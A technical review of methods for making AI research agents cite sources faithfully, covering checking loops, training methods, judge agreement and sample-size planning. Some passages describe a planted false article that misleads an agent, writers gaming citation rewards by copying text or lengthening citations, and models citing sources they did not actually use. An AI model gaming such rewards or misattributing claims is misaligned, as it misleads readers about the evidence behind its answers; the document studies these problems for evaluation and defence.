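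To validate the method, two people labelled each of 50 AI-Q sentences, and a third settled disagreements. The method matched the final label for 76% of the sentences, with a margin of error of about 12 points because the sample is small, so the error counts are approximate. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.62 between the method and the final labels, and 0.71 between the two people.

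| System | Orchestrator's model | Citation recall | Errors that start with the orchestrator | Hallucinations among all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | GPT-5.2 | 58.7% | 84.7% | 31% |
| MS-Agent | GPT-5 | 28.5% | 52.6% | 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | gpt-oss-20b | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

AI-Q's 84.7% is surprising because its orchestrator made mistakes in only 31% of the sentences sampled from it, against 71% for the researchers. But many of the researchers' mistakes never reach the report. The method also works backwards and stops at the first agent with an error, so if the researcher and the orchestrator both got a claim wrong, it attributes the error to the orchestrator. It does the same when the orchestrator uses a note that the researcher failed to cite. The 84.7% is probably best read as the share of errors to which the orchestrator contributed.

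TrajectoryKit made a different kind of error, in which its orchestrator often invented a statistic and cited a source that doesn't contain it. The study attributes this to the smaller model, which is plausible, though the systems also differ in other ways. This suggests that improving how a small model cites sources won't be enough on its own.

### Two small changes to AI-Q

Raw snippets from single web pages were the most reliable text in AI-Q, and only 3.8% of them had lost important context. The study therefore tried removing the researchers' notes, so that the orchestrator read only the accompanying snippets. A separate test kept the notes and added one sentence to the orchestrator's prompt telling it not to use information "which is not backed by citations". Neither version has a checker. The table gives the results on 50 questions, with standard errors.

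| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 64.5 ± 3.9 | 87.6 ± 3.0 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Snippets instead of notes | 69.7 ± 4.1 | 94.1 ± 2.0 | 52.4 ± 0.7 |
| Added instruction | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 91.0 ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |

The gains in recall could be due to chance. If the scores were independent, the instruction's gain of 5.1 points would have a standard error of 5.0 (√(3.9² + 3.2²)) and a 95% interval from about −5 to 15. The interval for the snippets would run from about −6 to 16. All versions answered the same questions, so comparing them question by question might give narrower intervals, but the study doesn't report that comparison. The fact that both changes raised recall adds little evidence, because both were measured against the same baseline. If the unchanged system scored low by chance, both changes would look good.

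The evidence that the instruction changed the orchestrator's behaviour is better. Missing citations fell from 48% to 13% of its errors. But incomplete citations and reliance on uncited notes rose from 22% to 47% of errors, so the share for all citation errors fell only from 70% to 60%. The orchestrator seems to have cited more often without always citing the right sources.

For comparison, suppose AI-Q's citation recall were its support rate, and a loop deleted every claim that failed a checker with the error rates assumed earlier (it keeps 80% of supported claims and mistakenly passes 20% of unsupported ones). The support rate would rise from 65% to 88%, a far larger gain than from either change, but the loop would delete 41% of the claims. With the added instruction, the same loop would reach 90% and delete 38%. On these figures, the instruction can't replace the loop, but it takes almost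 no extra work and slightly reduces the share of claims the loop deletes.

### Telling the agent to verify

*DRNOISE* (2026) is a benchmark that tests, among other things, whether telling an agent to verify helps when one source is wrong. The agent can work out the answer to each of the 100 questions from scattered records. For example, certificates and delivery logs show that Brindle Components was the only supplier with a valid safety certificate and three punctual deliveries in March. The researchers then add one ordinary-looking article that names a different supplier, Orison Fabrication.

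In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 81 questions correctly without the false article and 12 with it. The researchers then added one of three instructions to the prompt.

| Instruction | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| Verify the answer against the retrieved documents and keep searching | 28 |
| Don't trust a summary that states the answer; check it against records | 67 |
| Cite at least two independent records before answering | 64 |

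The general instruction helped, but most answers were still wrong. The two stronger instructions describe the trap, since they tell the model to prefer records to summaries. The researchers call them "attack-aware" and don't present them as a fair test of a defence. Their results show that GPT-5.4 can usually handle the conflict when it is told what to look for.

These scores measure accuracy, and the same answers could still score high on citation support. An agent that names Orison Fabrication and cites the false article has made a fully supported claim, so a loop that checks only the cited source would pass it. The general instruction may have achieved so little because the agent had retrieved a document that supported its answer.

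The agent's access to evidence mattered at least as much as its instructions. With the false article present, the agent retrieved some of the true records for every question but all of them for only 16. When the researchers put all the records into the prompt, GPT-5.4 answered 91 questions correctly despite the false article.

### FineRef: learning to correct a draft

Training changes the model itself. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, a program gives each one a score, called a reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

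Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FineRef*, use both to teach a 7-billion-parameter writer to carry out a small loop by itself. The writer attempts an answer, labels each citation, and then writes a corrected answer. A citation can be correct, mismatched (the source doesn't support the sentence) or irrelevant (the source supports the sentence but doesn't bear on the question). They create the training examples in four steps:

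1. The writer drafts a cited answer.
2. AlignScore, a small model that scores whether a text agrees with its source, finds the mismatches. A second model finds the irrelevant citations. On a sample of 400, two people judged over 90% of the resulting labels correct.
3. GPT-4o corrects the draft using the labels. The correction becomes an example only if its citation score reaches 0.8, its answer score reaches 0.45 and both beat the draft's.
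4. The writer trains on these examples, then on its own successful corrections, with labels from the two checking models in place of its own.

Reinforcement learning follows, with three rewards:

labelling = (right labels − wrong labels) ÷ all labels

quality = +1 if the citation and answer scores both reach their thresholds, otherwise −1

gain = +1 if the correction is at least as good as the attempt on both scores, otherwise −1

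The quality reward applies to both the attempt and the correction, with lower thresholds for the attempt (0.7 and 0.4). The writer earns the gain reward even if the correction only scores the same as the attempt, so it can get that reward by copying its attempt unchanged. Whether copying is a good strategy then depends on the quality reward.

The table shows results for Mistral-Orca-7B on two of ALCE's question sets. CaLF, an earlier method, trains a writer on its own answers, using only those whose citations a consistency model accepts. A CaLF writer produces each answer only once.

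| Method | Citation F1, ASQA | Correctness, ASQA | Citation F1, ELI5 | Correctness, ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with examples | 55.6 | 40.2 | 43.3 | 20.8 |
| Fine-tuning on a few examples | 62.6 | 38.4 | 57.7 | 17.3 |
| CaLF | 81.5 | 41.7 | 73.1 | 18.4 |
| FineRef | 84.9 | 43.1 | 76.3 | 21.4 |

The judge is not AlignScore and had different training data, so the gains don't come from using the same checker to improve the citations and to grade them. But CaLF achieves most of the improvement in citations without a correction step. FineRef's lead of 3.4 points on ASQA is only a little larger than CaLF's standard deviation over three runs (2.5). FineRef's clearer advantage may be in correctness on ELI5, where CaLF scored below a simple prompt.

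Within FineRef, the correction makes a large difference. On ASQA, it raised citation F1 from 77.4 to 84.7 and correctness from 38.6 to 43.1. However, FineRef's attempt was worse than CaLF's only answer, so part of the gain makes up for a weaker start. The lower thresholds for attempts may be one reason the start was weaker.

Peng and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. Removing the labelling step lowered the scores most, from 85.2 to 79.4 for citation F1 and from 43.4 to 38.2 for correctness. Without reinforcement learning, F1 was 80.6. (The paper's text gives this loss as 3.6 points, but the scores differ by 4.6.) When GPT-4 gave one overall verdict on the attempt instead of a label for each citation, F1 was 81.1, so telling the writer which citation is wrong seems to help.

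The citation skill a writer learns in training transfers only partly to other kinds of question. A FineRef writer trained on ASQA had a citation F1 of 59.1 on ELI5, compared with 76.3 for one trained on ELI5. A builder would therefore want training questions that resemble the ones users will ask.

### SelfCite: removing the cited text

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, get a training signal from the writer itself, with no checker. They measure how likely the writer is to produce a statement when it sees only the cited sentences, and how likely when it sees everything else:

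reward = log p(statement given only the cited sentences) − log p(statement given all the other sentences)

Suppose the Aldmouth writer writes that inspectors found cracks in two girders. If the writer cites the inspection report (D), the statement might have a probability of 0.015 given D alone and 0.0001 given everything except D. The reward is then ln(0.015 ÷ 0.0001), or about 5. If the writer cites the town history (B) instead, the statement is unlikely given B alone and likely given the rest, so the reward is negative.

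This signal is closer to measuring whether the writer relied on a source than whether the source supports the claim. The writer may have misread the traffic survey (C) when it wrote that ring-road traffic rose by a third. Without C, it probably wouldn't have produced that figure, so citing C earns a high reward even though C contradicts the claim. A good citation could earn a low reward if the writer already knew that the claim was true.

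The system can use the signal to select citations while it answers. For each statement, the writer proposes ten sets of citations, and the system keeps the set with the highest reward without changing the statement. Chuang and colleagues then trained the writer on 2,000 questions about long documents to prefer the selected citations to its original ones. GPT-4o judged whether the citations supported the statements.

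| Version of the 8B writer | Citation F1 | Average citation length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 73.8 | 84 |
| Best of ten | 77.5 | 93 |
| After training | 77.9 | 106 |
| After training, best of ten | 79.1 | 95 |

Training hardly changed answer correctness (69.6 to 69.8). The starting model had already learned from 45,000 examples how to cite, which explains its high initial score.

The training is easy to get wrong. The selected citations tend to be slightly longer, so a writer can learn to make its citations longer instead of better. Chuang and colleagues prevented this by padding the shorter original citations with random nearby sentences. On one set of questions, training with the padding raised F1 from 64.1 to 71.5, while training without it lowered F1 to 60.5. Using 8,000 examples instead of 2,000 reduced F1 to 64.4 and made the citations almost twice as long.

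### Rewards for supported citations

Several recent research agents learned from a reward that includes a score for their citations. A reward for correct answers alone gives a model no direct reason to rely on the sources it cites. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an 8-billion-parameter agent mainly on rubrics, lists of things a good answer to each question should contain. They added a citation reward, for which a judge model scores every claim:

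recall = 1 if the cited snippets fully support the claim, 0.5 if partially, 0 if not

precision = 1 if the snippets are relevant, otherwise 0

The reward uses the average F1 of these scores, along with the share of citations that point to something the agent really retrieved.

Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's score from 72.3 to 88.3 on a science benchmark that partly measures citation quality, but the citation reward may have contributed little to that gain. Shao and colleagues continued one training run both with and without the reward, and the two versions performed about equally well. They conclude that the rubrics produce the gains, though citation quality could still differ between versions with similar overall scores.

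Models can also exploit such a reward by copying retrieved text word for word, which makes high citation precision easy to get. Shao and colleagues give this copying as an example of behaviour their rubrics can penalize. The judge reads only the cited snippets, so it can't penalize a claim for ignoring a limit stated elsewhere. That may help explain why Singha Roy and colleagues found material smoothing in 61% of DR Tulu's main conclusions.

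Other systems give citations a modest weight. The citation score makes up 20% of the reward in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) and 15% in *Dr.Credit* (2026). In *Dr.Credit*, 40% of the citation score is for references that lead to material the agent collected. An agent whose references all did so would earn 0.06 out of a possible 0.15, even if none of them supported its claims.

*Dr.Credit* scores support as the harmonic mean of how well the sources support the claim together and the share of them that support it individually. This could give a good citation a low score. Calculating the Aldmouth bridge's age of 94 years, for example, takes one date from the news report and another from the town history. If a source counts only when it supports the whole claim by itself, that share is zero, which makes the score zero.

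*Chaining the Evidence* (2026) builds citations into the main reward instead. It splits each training question into the facts that lead to the answer. The agent gets credit for a fact only if the cited web pages support it and it connects to the final answer through other supported facts. This makes it harder to earn a high reward by giving the right answer with unrelated citations. However, the method needs questions with a known chain of facts, and most requests for a long report don't have one.

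### Cost per answer

Training moves most of the cost to before the first answer, while a loop adds to the cost of every answer.

| Option | Extra work per answer | Work beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Added instruction | About a dozen prompt tokens | None |
| SelfCite, best of ten | Ten proposed citations per statement, plus scoring | None |
| SelfCite after training | Almost none | Training on 2,000 questions |
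| CaLF | None | Repeated training on filtered answers |
| FineRef | Labels and a second full answer | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| VeriCite | Up to 11 more calls to the writer, plus an entailment model | None |

When SelfCite is used without training, selecting citations takes considerable computation. SelfCite has about five proposed citations per statement after removing duplicates, and each needs two probability calculations, one of them over nearly the whole document.

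FineRef is not necessarily faster than a loop. On the laptop in the earlier example, a draft took 32 seconds. Writing another 1,600 tokens for the correction would take 25 seconds, and labeling 20 citations perhaps three more, for a total of about 60 seconds. The loop with an entailment checker took 59 seconds when it used only the excerpts given to the writer. This is the fair comparison because FineRef's writer is also given only the passages in its prompt.

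Full training of a research agent is far more expensive. DR Tulu's final run took 27,000 GPU hours. At an assumed $2 per hour, that is $54,000, which would pay for a checking loop that costs half a cent per answer on about 11 million answers. The training also improved much besides citations. DR Tulu costs about $0.002 per question to run, compared with $1.80 for OpenAI's research agent, mainly because it is a small model that uses mostly free search tools.

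SelfCite offers the cleanest comparison between selection at answer time and training, because both versions use the same writer and the same signal. They scored almost the same: selection alone reached 77.5, a gain of 3.7 points, and training alone reached 77.9, a gain of 4.1. Using both added 5.3 points, less than the 7.8-point sum of the separate gains, so the gains partly overlapped.

Nobody has made an equally well-controlled comparison with a loop that has a separate checker. Peng and colleagues compare FineRef with Self-RAG, which grades its own sentences as it writes. With Llama 2 writers, FineRef had a citation F1 of 68.4 on ELI5 and Self-RAG had 27.6, but FineRef had trained on ELI5 examples. VTG scored 90.4 on ASQA, above FineRef's 84.9, but VTG used a larger writer and could search again. Neither result separates the effect of the method from the effects of the model and the search.

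The missing experiment would test one writer under four conditions: no change, training, a checking loop, and both training and the loop. The overlap in SelfCite's gains suggests that a loop would help a trained writer less than an untrained one. But a separate checker might add more than SelfCite's second round of selection did, because it can catch the misread figures that SelfCite's signal rewards.

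## Measuring whether the loop improved the citations

Even a controlled experiment needs a fair way to score the answers. The loop uses a model to filter which claims reach the reader, and careless scoring can miss that model's mistakes.

### When the checker is also the judge

In the earlier deletion example, a checker that keeps 80% of the supported claims and 20% of the unsupported ones raises the true support rate from 0.44 to 0.76.

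If the model that checked the claims during writing also judges the finished answer, with the same sources and threshold, it will pass every surviving claim again, and the measured support rate will be 1.00. Any consistent checker would get this score, even one that ignored the sources and passed only sentences with an even number of words.

*Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026), which covers small models that write clinical notes, makes the same argument. The loop is designed to produce notes that its checker accepts, so acceptance can't show that the notes improved. The study therefore also compares the notes with reference notes that no model in the loop reads.

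It is unclear whether VeriCite's results have this problem. Qian and colleagues say that TRUE is the checker and that they use ALCE's citation measures, but not which model computes those measures. That model is usually TRUE, so the checker and judge may well be the same. Even if they are, the scores would stay below 100 because VeriCite rewrites the answer after the check. On the 200 questions used to compare checkers, citation recall was 84.9 with TRUE as the checker and 82.8 with DeepSeek-R1, and precision was almost equal. Most of the improvement therefore probably doesn't depend on a shared model, but scoring the finished answers with another judge would be a better test.

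### Different models with the same mistakes

A second model helps as a judge only if its mistakes differ from the checker's. The table shows what different judges would measure in the deletion example. Each judge has the same error rates as the checker. The "partly shared" judge repeats the checker's verdict on a random half of the claims and judges the rest independently.

| Judge | Draft | After deletion | Apparent gain |
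|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| Same model as the checker | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Partly shared mistakes | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Independent mistakes | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.19 |

The independent judge understates the gain because it rejects some good claims and accepts some bad ones in both versions. If people have labelled enough claims to estimate the share of supported claims the judge passes (s) and the share of unsupported ones it passes (f), a simple formula corrects for this:

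true support rate = (measured rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

Here that gives (0.655 − 0.2) ÷ 0.6 = 0.76. If the judge makes some of the same mistakes as the checker, s and f will change after the loop, because the surviving claims are the ones the checker accepted. So people should label claims from both versions.

Models trained on the same examples can make the same mistakes. If the people who labelled a training set often accepted "caused" where the source had "may have contributed", every model trained on it may learn to accept the Aldmouth lorry claim. For this reason, Guan gives more weight to the human ratings of CAMS than to its separate evaluator.

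Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight judges on 624 citations, asking whether each source was relevant and whether it supported the claim. The published scores imply that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B matched the human-reviewed labels on about 84% of verdicts and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on about 83%. The two models agreed with each other on 94% of verdicts, compared with about 77% if their mistakes had been independent.

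Most of the judges' mistakes were about relevance, and both judges had the same instructions, which partly define relevance as supporting the claim. Some of the overlap in their mistakes may therefore come from those instructions. A builder should choose a judge from a different model family and also write the judge's instructions separately from the checker's.

### How closely judges agree with people

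Studies usually report agreement as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa can be low even when two raters agree on most claims. If each rater passes 90% of the claims, they will agree on 82% by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually agree on 88%, kappa is only 0.33. If each passed half the claims, 88% agreement would give a kappa of 0.76.

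Recent figures vary widely. *EJAI* (2026) evaluates an AI system that answers environmental justice questions about data centres, and *GANDR* (2026) evaluates legal answers. The table compares their results with Leung and colleagues' results for factual support and *LegalCiteTrust*'s results for Chinese legal reports.

| Study | Judge | Kappa with people | Kappa between people |
|---|---|---|---|
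| *EJAI* | GPT-4o | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| *GANDR* | The system's own citation audit | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| Leung and colleagues | Eight general-purpose models | 0.58 to 0.70 | not given |
| *LegalCiteTrust* | A language model | 0.82 | not given |

The tasks differ, so these figures can't be used to rank the judges. In *EJAI*, kappa was also low between the human judges, although their raw agreement was high. *LegalCiteTrust*'s figure includes whether the cited law or case exists, which is probably easier to judge than whether it supports the claim.

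In the most worrying result, from *GANDR*, the two law-trained annotators agreed closely with each other but not with the audit. The audit and the annotators often marked the same claim as lacking full support but gave it different labels. Of 35 claims labeled "miscited" in the audit, the annotators gave 15 the same label. A loop that chooses its repair by label would often make the wrong repair, even if it correctly identified which claims needed one.

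Whether a judge is too lenient or too strict depends on the material. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers assessed 80 claims from generated reports. The judge and the researchers agreed on whether the sources fully supported the claim in 69% of cases. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge rated the claim fully supported and the researchers didn't. If the other 15% went the opposite way, the judge's support rate was about 22 percentage points higher than the researchers'.

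Leung and colleagues found the opposite problem, with judges that rejected between 18% and 47% of the supported claims but caught at least about 86% of even the subtlest planted errors. Planted errors, such as a Taylor series described as a finite sum, may be easier to catch than the overstatements in real reports. The benchmark also consists of a single report, and two of the eight judges helped make its labels.

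More expensive judges weren't reliably better. The most expensive of the eight cost 49 times as much per verdict as the cheapest, but their confidence intervals for factual support overlapped.

The definition of support can matter more than the choice of judge. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) asks models to back clinical claims with exact quotations. Its two judges agreed with a kappa of 0.62 to 0.85, depending on which model wrote the claims. But one judge found full support for 35.9% of Claude Sonnet 5's claims and at least partial support for 99.0%. Anyone comparing two versions of a system should decide how to count partial support before seeing the results.

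### A higher rate from a shorter answer

If the support rate is the only measure, a loop can look better than it is, even with a perfect judge. The table shows the deletion example for a draft with 20 cited claims, using the times from the laptop estimate.

| Measure | Draft | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Support rate | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Cited claims | 20 | 9.3 |
| Supported claims | 8.8 | 7.0 |
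| Unsupported claims | 11.2 | 2.2 |
| Time | 32 s | 83 s |

The loop removes nine unsupported claims but also almost two supported ones. That is probably a good trade for a medical answer, but someone collecting leads for further research might prefer the draft.

A stricter checker can raise the rate further. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, 84.1% of the claims that the decision model labeled as supported really were. Keeping only its most confident verdicts raised the share to 97.1%, but those verdicts covered just 35.2% of all claims.

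Averages can also hide what the system left out. At that strictest setting, the model's balanced accuracy was averaged over nine datasets instead of 11, because the other two no longer had both supported and unsupported claims. Those two were among the model's three worst, so dropping them raised the average. The same thing happens if a loop deletes every claim in some answers and the average support rate then skips those answers.

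Measuring what an answer leaves out requires a list of what it should contain. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) takes this list from Formula 1 race data, which records every pit stop, tyre change and finishing position. Six models used the data to explain strategic decisions in three languages. Precision is the share of an explanation's claims that the data supports, and recall is the share of the relevant facts that the explanation states correctly.

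| Model | Language | Precision | Recall | F1 | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | Portuguese | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 | 4.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Portuguese | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 | 11.7 |
| Grok 4.3 | English | 0.878 | 0.838 | 0.858 | 8.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | English | 0.897 | 0.730 | 0.805 | 8.2 |

In Portuguese, Grok was the most precise model but had the lowest F1, although three other models were within 0.02 of it. In English, Grok had the highest F1, though a content filter had blocked 71 of its 207 prompts. Measuring coverage can therefore help or hurt the same model's score, depending on how much it writes.

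Asking for more detail didn't fix the omissions. When Santillana told five of the models to state every fact the data supported, their average recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47. Gupta chose the pass rate and the number of verified claims as measures before running the VerityGate experiments, and treats them as equally important.

### Answering with faithfulness

Filice, Haramaty and colleagues (2025), in *Generate but Verify*, combine these concerns in a task they call answering with faithfulness. For each question, the system receives some passages and returns an answer, along with a yes-or-no prediction of whether the passages support it. Two measures score the answer and the prediction together:

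precision = supported answers marked "yes" ÷ all answers marked "yes"

recall = supported answers marked "yes" ÷ questions the passages can answer

Recall has a large denominator on purpose. It counts every question for which a supported answer was possible, including those the system got wrong. It can be split into two parts:

recall = (supported answers marked "yes" ÷ all supported answers) × (all supported answers ÷ questions the passages can answer)

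The first part falls when the checker rejects good answers, and the second when the writer fails to produce them.

The same idea can be applied to claims in a long answer. Suppose the sources in the deletion example could support 16 relevant points, and each of the draft's 8.8 supported claims makes a different one. The writer then covers 55% of the possible points and the checker keeps 80% of those, so recall is 0.44, while precision is 0.76. Improving the writer or the search could therefore raise recall more than making the checker more lenient. This extension requires a list of the possible points and a rule for partial support. Filice and colleagues tested only short factual questions, in part because a long answer may be only partially supported.

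They compared checking before the answer is written with checking afterward. Beforehand, the model predicts from the passages alone whether they contain an answer. Afterward, an entailment check tests the answer itself. A small DeBERTa model runs this check for the smaller writing models, and the largest ones check their own answers. These are the F1 scores, averaged over three question sets, for writing models that first reason about the passages.

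| Writer | Accept everything | Check passages first | Check the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3B | 61.8 | 61.8 | 63.7 |
| Llama 3B | 56.7 | 56.9 | 59.0 |
| Llama 8B | 61.9 | 62.8 | 64.5 |
| Llama 70B | 66.4 | 70.2 | 70.8 |

Checking the answer worked best for all four, though by less than a point for the largest. The scores avoid the shared-judge problem because the judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared each answer with a known correct one. But the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on the same questions, which slightly favours the methods with an adjustable threshold. For a later test, they set the threshold on four-fifths of the questions and tested it on the rest, which is safer.

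Filice and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a method with better precision and recall makes the whole system more useful, whether the system handles rejected answers by declining to answer, passing the question to a larger model, or some other fallback. The main condition is that the fallback works equally well on questions whose answers were accepted and questions whose answers were rejected. In practice, a question the writing model answers badly may also be hard for the larger model, so a builder still needs to measure the complete system.

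### A test procedure

A fair test of a loop could go as follows:

1. Choose the main measures, the rule for partial support and all thresholds in advance, using separate questions.
2. Run the same writer on the same questions and sources, with and without the loop. Save the loop's first drafts, so that any change can be traced to a repair.
3. Give both versions the same token budget, counting everything that every model reads and writes. The plain version could use the tokens that the loop spends on checks and repairs to read longer excerpts or write several drafts. Otherwise, the test may only show that more computation helps.
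4. Score both versions with a judge from another model family that has no part in the loop. Give it the full cited text, not just the writer's excerpt.
5. Have people label a random sample of claims from both versions, without knowing which version each came from. Use the labels to estimate the judge's error rates in each version.
6. Have people split a few answers into claims themselves. In *GANDR*, the annotators labelled claims that the tool had already split, so they couldn't detect any it had missed.
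7. Repeat the test with at least three random seeds. Chaganti used one, so the study's confidence intervals cover the choice of questions but not the variation between runs of the writer.
8. Report the support rate, source coverage, number of supported claims and cost together. Count an answer with no remaining claims as zero for coverage, and report how many such answers there are.

### How many claims to score

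Suppose the true support rate is 0.45 without the loop and 0.55 with it. A common standard is an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) at the 5% significance level. If the claims are independent, each version needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

n = 7.84 × 0.495 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 390 claims

Halving the difference to five points roughly quadruples the number of claims needed. An imperfect judge also increases it. With s = 0.8 and f = 0.2, an independent judge would measure 0.47 and 0.53, which reduces the original ten-point difference to six points, so the test would need almost 1,100 claims per version.

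Claims from one answer aren't independent, because they share a question, a set of sources and often a mistake. If each answer has m claims and the correlation between claims in the same answer is ρ, the required number is larger by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

For answers with 20 claims each, this gives:

| Correlation (ρ) | Factor | Claims per version | Answers per version |
|---|---|---|---|
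| 0 | 1.00 | 390 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 760 | 38 |
| 0.10 | 2.90 | 1,130 | 57 |
| 0.30 | 6.70 | 2,610 | 131 |

If the loop deletes claims, each answer has fewer left to check, so the evaluation needs more answers to reach the required number of claims. With nine claims left per answer and a correlation of 0.10 between claims in the same answer, it needs about 700 claims from 78 answers.

Using the same questions for both versions can reduce these numbers, because differences in difficulty between questions partly cancel out. Chaganti's experiment with longer excerpts gives an idea of how much variation remains. Over 63 questions, the 95% interval for the change in support rate ran from 0.08 to 0.19, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.22 between questions. The number of questions needed to detect a change of 0.10 is then:

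n = 7.84 × 0.22² ÷ 0.10² ≈ 38 questions

That is manageable, at roughly 760 claims per version, though a different writer or judge could produce more variation. Extra seeds reduce the noise within each question but don't count as extra questions.

Detecting a large gain takes far fewer labels. Telling 0.44 from 0.76, the change in the deletion example, would take only about 33 independent labeled claims per version. A builder could pick one claim at random from each of 33 answers from each version and label them by hand, without an automatic judge.

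## Whether the writer used the source it cites

Even a perfectly measured support rate covers only half of citation faithfulness, because it can't detect post-rationalization, where the writer finds a source for a claim it could already make without one. In the Aldmouth example, the writer made the claim that salt air makes steel rust faster this way, and matched it with an engineering handbook afterwards.

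In the Berlin example from Wallat and colleagues, a second document mentions only the city's nightlife. A writer that answers from memory and picks its citation by matching words might cite either document, but a support check could catch only the nightlife citation. The researchers therefore propose two conditions that an experimenter can test by changing the documents. If the relevant fact in a cited document changes, the statement should change too, or the writer should get it from somewhere else. Adding irrelevant text shouldn't change the citation if the answer stays the same.

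### Planting words in the wrong document

The published version of their study, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025), tests the second condition on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to cite documents. The model answered real Google questions from five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a short cited phrase from the answer, typically four tokens long, added it to another document and asked the same question again. In one case, they added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the model named Weathers and cited the Nixon passage alongside two of the original sources.

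The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document came from an unrelated question, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. These figures exclude the 30% to 37% of cases in which the planted phrase didn't reappear in the new answer. With those cases included, the shares are 9%, 39% and 35%. The figures measure how often a planted phrase leads the model to cite the document, so they don't mean that 57% of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful.

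Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test in September 2026 with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control. They copied four consecutive words from a cited sentence into a passage that the search had returned but the sentence didn't cite. The original source stayed in place. They then subtracted how often the model cited the same passage without the planted words:

attributable rate = share citing the passage with the words − share citing it without them

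In the main test, the control is zero by design, because without the four words the input is the original one, for which the model had not cited that passage. The control matters more in other versions of the test. When the researchers planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence, and counted a citation anywhere in the answer, the model cited the passage 79% to 90% of the time. Without the planted words, the figure was 100%, because the original answers cited all of these passages.

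They also tested three search agents trained from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning, with rewards based mainly on correct final answers. All four models received the same passages and couldn't search for more. The table shows the attributable rates in the main test.

| Questions | Passages from | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | Wikipedia | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
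| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan's estimate of one unfaithful citation in seven fits the base model's results on NQ and HAGRID. The three Wikipedia datasets together give 12.9%, or about one in eight. The rate is much lower on web pages, so a figure from one dataset doesn't describe the model in general.

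None of the agents trained for correct answers was significantly better than the base model on any dataset, and R-Search was significantly worse on RAGTruth, by 3.0 points (95% interval 1.2 to 4.8). The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about seven points or more, so a small improvement remains possible. The agents might also cite differently when they do their own searching. The result is unsurprising, since none of the rewards depended on the citations.

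The base model's 14% on NQ is far below the 57% for Command R+ on questions from the same collection. The prompt may explain part of the gap. Khan and Bhuyan required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could cite the altered passage only in place of the real source. Command R+ could add it to a list of citations, as it did with the Nixon passage.

The meaning of a moved citation is also debatable. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited the article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary. The summary already mentioned the Joker, so a model told to use only the passages might reasonably treat the added words as evidence. Khan and Bhuyan raise this objection themselves and haven't checked by hand how often it applies. The model may also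 have taken its answer from the Ledger article and then cited the wrong passage. The test therefore shows that matching words can determine a citation, but it doesn't show that the answer came from memory.

Evidence from inside a model also supports this. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B a question with either a relevant document or an unrelated one, then copied internal signals from one run into the other to see which ones changed its decision to cite. The decision depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the document and the question, such as "Uganda" in a question about its capital. The signals at the answer itself mattered less than expected, so Van Dort and Heuss suggest that citing may run in parallel with answering. However, they didn't trace how the model produced its answers, and the unrelated documents were about other subjects. A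 document about Uganda that omits the capital would better test whether the model matches names or reads for the fact.

### Changing a fact in the sources

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) test the first condition in *Cited but Unused*. They find a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages, replace it with a false one throughout the passages, and ask the question again. The model used the passages if it gives the false number, and its memory if it repeats the original. In one case, a model still dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1037, with two citations, although the date in the passages had been changed to 1866.

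Across five Qwen2.5 models, the share of answers drawn from memory rose from 1.2% in the model with 0.5 billion parameters to 13.3% in the one with 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B drew 15.7% of its answers from memory, about twice the share for the Qwen model of similar size. The four largest models added citations to claims from memory about as often as to claims from the passages.

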